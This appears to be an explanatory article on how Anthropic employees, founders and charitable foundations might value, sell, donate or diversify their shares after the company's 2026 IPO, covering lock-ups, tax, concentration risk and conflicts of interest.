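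Published valuations conflict because they count different shares. In Cameron's article, Anthropic is worth over $2 trillion at its first-day peak and $1.27 trillion at the close, although the share price fell by only about 16% in between. The higher figure is consistent with including shares that staff options and similar promises will create later, and the lower one with leaving them out. Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* lists 7.58 billion shares at $96 each, which comes to $0.73 trillion, but gives the company's value as $1.27 trillion. The 7.58 billion are Class A shares. Anthropic also has 5.64 billion Class N shares, which have no votes but the same claim on profits.

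| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Value at $119.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A only | 7.7 billion | $0.64 trillion | $0.93 trillion |
| All existing shares | 13.4 billion | $1.1 trillion | $1.6 trillion |
| Existing and promised shares | About 18 billion | $1.5 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The last row starts from the $1.5 trillion figure that Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cites from Axios. Employees should use that row to work out what fraction of the company they own, because the promised shares will dilute every shareholder.

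### Who can sell, and what they have pledged

Most shareholders agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for some time after the IPO. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) describes an exception for current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. From the first trading day, this group could sell up to 10% of its locked shares, or about 315 million.

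According to MarketWatch, up to 303 million more shares become free to sell on both 15 December and 5 January, then up to 353 million on both 19 January and 2 February. Another 1.7 billion follow just after the company reports its 2026 results, and the rest come in stages over the next year. Many employees therefore can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

Much of this stock is meant for charity. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, a pledge that AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values at $112 billion at the offer price. At $119.68 a share, it is worth about $161 billion. In March, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's February valuation. The amount charities might receive has more than quadrupled in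 ten months, and it could shrink just as quickly.

Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of equity with Class N shares. About half the staff take part, according to a company announcement quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits another 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The company expects the fund and the pledges together to direct roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. At the early December price, a fifth of the existing shares is worth about $320 billion.

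The new fund makes the concentration worse because it gains most when everyone else with Anthropic shares is already rich. For every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline, the board can add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund. If that happens once, the fund's stake goes from 5% to 7% of a company worth 1.5 times as much, so the stake is worth 2.1 times as much.

### When a cause holds one share

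Even a donor with only $2 million of Anthropic shares has to consider what other donors to the same cause hold. If they hold the same shares, a collapse in the share price would wipe out the $2 million along with most of the cause's other funding.

Suppose Anthropic shares will either gain 60% or lose 40% over the next year, with equal chances, so they earn 10% on average. The rest of the cause's money is in cash, and γ is 1. The table shows the expected benefit of one more dollar in each of four assets. The other two risky assets have the same possible gains and losses as Anthropic shares.

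| Asset | Average return | Benefit if 80% of the cause's money is in Anthropic | Benefit if 20% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| Other AI shares (correlation 0.5 with Anthropic) | 10% | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Unrelated shares | 10% | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Cash | 0% | 1.07 | 0.99 |

An investor with 80% of their portfolio in Anthropic does more good by putting the next dollar in cash than in more Anthropic shares, even though the shares earn ten percentage points more. For that dollar to do as much good in Anthropic as in other AI shares, Anthropic would have to return about nine points more than they do in both outcomes. If the investor had only 20% in Anthropic, it would have to return about two points more.

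The answer therefore depends on which cause the employee plans to fund. AI safety relies heavily on donors who got rich from AI, notably Anthropic's staff and early investors. Malaria charities have many funders with no connection to the company, so an employee who plans to give to them has less reason to worry about what other donors hold, though the ordinary reasons to diversify still apply.

Donors usually cite FTX as a warning. When it collapsed, charities lost grants that its Future Fund had promised them. A comment under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* puts the fund's awards at only about $150 million to $200 million, so most of the loss was money that people had expected and planned around. Another comment, under *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, argues that the fraud was unusual but that the failure of a young, unprofitable, fast-growing company was predictable.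 Either way, effective altruists had relied too heavily on the money.

Anthropic has a real product and real revenue. Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats at the non-profit SecureBio, also pointed out to Transformer that charities wouldn't have to return gifts of honestly earned shares if the AI industry collapsed, whereas FTX's creditors could reclaim grants. In a crash, donors would lose the value of the shares they still held, but not the money they had already moved out of the company.

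### The case for selling early

Safety donors who favour early sales base their argument mainly on the cause's total portfolio. If they were starting with cash, they would never put most of a cause's money into one company, and already owning the shares doesn't make them a better investment.

They also think they can find similar returns elsewhere. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy can own chip makers, cloud companies and rival developers, and would profit if a competitor overtook Anthropic. A mix of AI shares keeps most of the bet on AI and removes much of the risk of picking the wrong company. Dickens finds that the first dollar from a concentrated holding should go into a diversified portfolio, which also supports selling, although it favours a broader mix than AI shares.

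A more speculative argument is that money might do more good if Anthropic fails. The dependable reason is that other donors would be poorer. A less careful developer might also be in the lead, which could make outside safety work and regulation more urgent, but could instead make the problem too hard for donations to affect. And if Anthropic did well and AI went safely, there might be excellent ways to improve the future that followed. The share price is also a poor guide to which developer leads, because it reflects costs, competition and interest rates as well.

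The position-size formula gives a rough test for the money an employee plans to keep. Suppose Anthropic shares have a volatility of 60% a year, twice what the earlier examples assumed for AI shares as a group, and an expected excess return of 8%. With a γ of 2, the employee should hold 11% of their wealth in the shares. To justify holding 95%, they would need to expect an excess return of 68% a year. If 8% is right, holding 95% is as bad as a sure loss of about a quarter of their wealth each year. Their situation is actually worse, because their salary and future share awards depend on the same company.

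### The case for holding on

Recent history supports employees who think the market undervalues Anthropic. In March, Transformer reported that buyers were struggling to find staff willing to sell at a valuation of $380 billion. Eight months later, the offer price valued the company at about four times as much. Part of that increase is money new investors put in, so each share rose by less, but employees who refused to sell still did very well.

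Anthropic's accounts can support either view of the next few years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, with $131 billion on hand. He also counts about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power, which the company would have to pay even if growth slowed. Gerry Tsoukalas, a management professor at Oxford, told Cameron that Anthropic now has to grow into a valuation "that assumes it wins at absolutely everything".

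Forecasts of enormous returns are opinions, including MacAskill and Davidson's view that AI investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold. A 20-fold rise from the early December price would make the existing shares worth $32 trillion, roughly a year of American output. That might happen if AI took over much of the economy, but Anthropic would also have to keep a large part of the gains for the holder, despite rivals, new share issues and governments. People who follow the company closely have misjudged much simpler questions. A commenter under *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* guessed that Anthropic had only a 30% chance of going public by the end of 2028.

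Employees may know things that the market doesn't, such as how good the next model is, but American law forbids trading on important private information. They can adopt a plan that fixes the dates and amounts of their sales in advance, which also saves them from deciding again after every jump in the price.

A single employee's sales are far too small to push the price down, since traders exchanged 857 million shares on the first day. The founders' sales could, because their $112 billion pledge is about 1.35 billion shares at the offer price, more than the company sold in the flotation. If trading settled at 100 million shares a day and the founders' sales made up a tenth of that, selling all the pledged shares would take about six and a half months.

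MarketWatch warns that the lock-up releases could depress the price over the next year. But the dates are public, so buyers should already have allowed for some of the selling, and the shares have risen by more than a third since the warning. Even if large sales cost donors 5% of the price, the benefit of diversifying in the 80% example is larger. Founders also have to consider whether heavy selling would lead other investors to doubt the company, which could make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

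Voting control gives Anthropic's founders less reason to keep their shares than it would at most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. That share has no claim on profits and is separate from the founders' ordinary shares. A separate trust generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely through the Class F share, with the trust taking over once enough of them have left. The founders could therefore sell most of their ordinary shares and stay in charge, though they should first check whether they must keep a minimum holding.

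Tax is a good reason to donate shares directly instead of selling them and donating the proceeds. Suppose an employee's share cost almost nothing and is now worth $120. If they sell it and pay 30% tax, they have $84 left to donate. Under US rules, an employee who gives a qualifying share directly to a charity usually avoids capital gains tax, and the charity can sell the share for the full $120. If Anthropic matches the gift one for one, charities receive $240.

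For shares that the employee does not plan to give away, waiting to sell mostly postpones the tax. Putting off a $36 tax bill for a year at 5% interest saves $1.80, or 1.5% of the share's value. That is a small reward for another year of exposure to a single company, though waiting a few weeks to qualify for a lower tax rate can be worthwhile.

### Moving the money into an AI fund

Donors who sell their Anthropic shares but remain optimistic about AI could put the money in a specialist AI fund. Until mid-2026, the results of such funds were a strong argument for doing so. Situational Awareness then lost 65% in the third quarter. An investor whose money had quintupled in the fund before the loss would have been left with 1.75 times the original amount, while one who joined at the start of that quarter was left with 35 cents per dollar.

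A fund that borrows also doesn't solve the donor's problem, because it replaces the risk that one company does badly with the risk that a brief fall forces the manager to sell everything. Situational Awareness owned a stake in Anthropic, so a donor who sold Anthropic shares to invest in the fund would have bought back part of what they sold. Past winners are a biased sample too, because few people recommend the AI funds that did badly from the start.

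The size of the founders' pledge also limits how it can be invested. At the offer price, it was nearly five times as large as Situational Awareness at its peak, and a manager with that much money would move the price of any small company they bought. Most of the money can only go into very large markets, where the realistic alternative is an inexpensive basket of AI shares combined with a broad fund.

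Even without borrowing, such a basket would protect a donor only partly. Anthropic's shares fell in November along with other technology stocks, according to AiSeek. Ordinary index funds will also soon hold some Anthropic shares. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, forecasts that the company will join the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on that exchange, so an employee who sells shares to buy a fund that tracks the index would still own some Anthropic stock.

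### Does owning AI shares speed up AI?

Some people think safety donors shouldn't own AI shares because the investment helps build what they fear. How much it helps depends on where the money goes. When a donor buys shares on the stock market, the money goes to the previous owner. The company benefits only if the purchase raises the share price slightly, making it cheaper to raise money or pay staff.

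Jonathan Harris estimated that each dollar invested in an average listed American company makes that company about three cents larger. A donor who bought $1 million of AI shares would add about $30,000 to the size of AI companies. For illustration, Harris values the hedge at 1% a year to a safety funder, or about $100,000 over ten years. On those numbers, the purchase does net harm only if a dollar added to the size of AI companies does more than three times as much harm as a dollar of safety grants does good.

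The effect could be several times larger for an AI developer, though, because it raises huge sums and spends them on growth. If the effect were 30 cents per dollar, the purchase would do net harm once a dollar of funding for the AI company did at least a third as much harm as a dollar of safety grants did good. Buying shares directly from a company also has a stronger effect. In Anthropic's IPO, 98% of the money went to the company, and investors in its early private rounds supplied money when fewer others were willing to.

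Harris estimates that an employee who sells $10 million of shares makes the company about $300,000 smaller, which adds very little to the case for selling. Anthropic also has plenty of cash at the moment, so a slightly lower share price would hardly slow it down.

### Does owning AI shares distort judgement?

The effect on the owner's judgement is harder to measure and probably matters more. Suppose an employee with 100,000 shares has to advise on whether a new model is safe to release. If a delay would reduce the $120 share price by 5%, it would cost the employee $600,000. If they had already sold 90% of their shares, it would cost them $60,000. Both are large sums, but the second is much easier to ignore when giving advice.

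People in AI safety disagree about whether staff who assess their employer's risks should give up their equity. Those in favour think outsiders would trust the assessments more, and that the staff would find it easier to reach unwelcome conclusions. A counterargument is that staff who keep their equity can be more persuasive inside the company, because they can tell colleagues that a delay would cost them money too. It is also unclear how much giving up equity would improve someone's thinking, since their salary, friendships and status would still depend on the company.

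Both sides can be right, depending on the job. Someone who writes public risk assessments needs outsiders' trust and gains more from selling. Keeping a stake might help someone who has to talk colleagues out of a launch, because they would share their colleagues' financial position, but a modest holding would be enough for that.

Pledging shares to charity removes only part of the conflict of interest. Founders who expect to give away 80% of their equity won't spend that money on themselves, but they may believe that every rise in the share price will save lives or fund research. This motive could be more dangerous than greed because it is a more comfortable reason to favour a launch. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the funder Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit last year to avoid profiting from it, according to AsiaOne. The transfer deals with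 their personal conflict, but the non-profit's money still depends on Anthropic until it sells the shares.

Recipients of donations can lose their independence too. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that Anthropic employees could be major donors to organisations that might do the reviewing. Transformer found that safety organisations' policies on such funding differ widely. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts funding from large developers. Several other safety organisations have no published rules about gifts from developers' staff.

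Critics also fear that donors from AI companies will avoid funding groups that want to pause AI. Selling the shares can't change a donor's opinions or friendships, but a successful campaign for regulation would no longer reduce the donor's budget.

### The order of decisions

Employees who plan to give some of their shares away could take the steps in this order:

1. List which shares they can sell on each date, what tax each sale would incur, and how much of their future pay also comes in shares.
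2. Decide how much to give, and take the company's match on it before selling anything meant for charity. A match is a certain gain, which no investment offers.
3. Choose the charitable account with care. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds, which give the donor a tax deduction now and let them recommend grants later. These funds can support charities but generally not political campaigns, so someone who wants to pay for political work needs to keep some money outside.
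4. From the remaining shares, sell enough to cover taxes and several years of living costs, in case the company cuts staff when its shares crash.
5. Ask how many Anthropic shares they would buy today with the same amount in cash, given that their pay already depends on the company. Sell the rest on dates fixed in advance.

The same question applies to the charitable account once it holds the shares. Matched gifts arrive as more Anthropic stock, so if the account never sells, the cause's funding will become more concentrated in one company, even if the match is generous.

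A founder with a stake of about $20 billion would still have roughly $4 billion after giving away 80%, so personal finances hardly matter and the important decisions concern the pledged shares. The founder should first confirm that selling won't affect control, then announce a sale schedule long enough to limit the effect on the share price. Moving the shares early into a foundation with independent trustees would let someone else sell them while the founder concentrates on the company. It would also replace the pledge with a completed gift. Transformer notes that pledges can fail because donors change their minds or are too busy to give.

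A foundation that receives Anthropic shares should start by estimating how much of its cause's future funding depends on the same company. It should count pledges of unsold shares at less than face value because some may never arrive. If the proportion is high, it should sell its shares as soon as it can. If it wants to hedge against fast AI progress, it can buy shares in other AI companies instead.

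The foundation should promise only grants that it could still pay after a crash. One with $1 billion in Anthropic shares that promises $150 million a year for five years owes $750 million, and a 50% fall in the share price would leave it $250 million short. If it sells $750 million of shares before making the promise and keeps the proceeds in short-term bonds, it can pay the grants whatever happens to the share price.

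A foundation that sells its stake early can hold the proceeds in a diversified portfolio for years if it expects to find better projects later. But Manifund points out that new organisations need time to work out what to do and hire people, and MacAskill agrees that the best spending now is often whatever will let donors give more effectively during an intelligence explosion. A foundation that plans to spend most of its money during that period should spend some now on the organisations that would have to use the rest.
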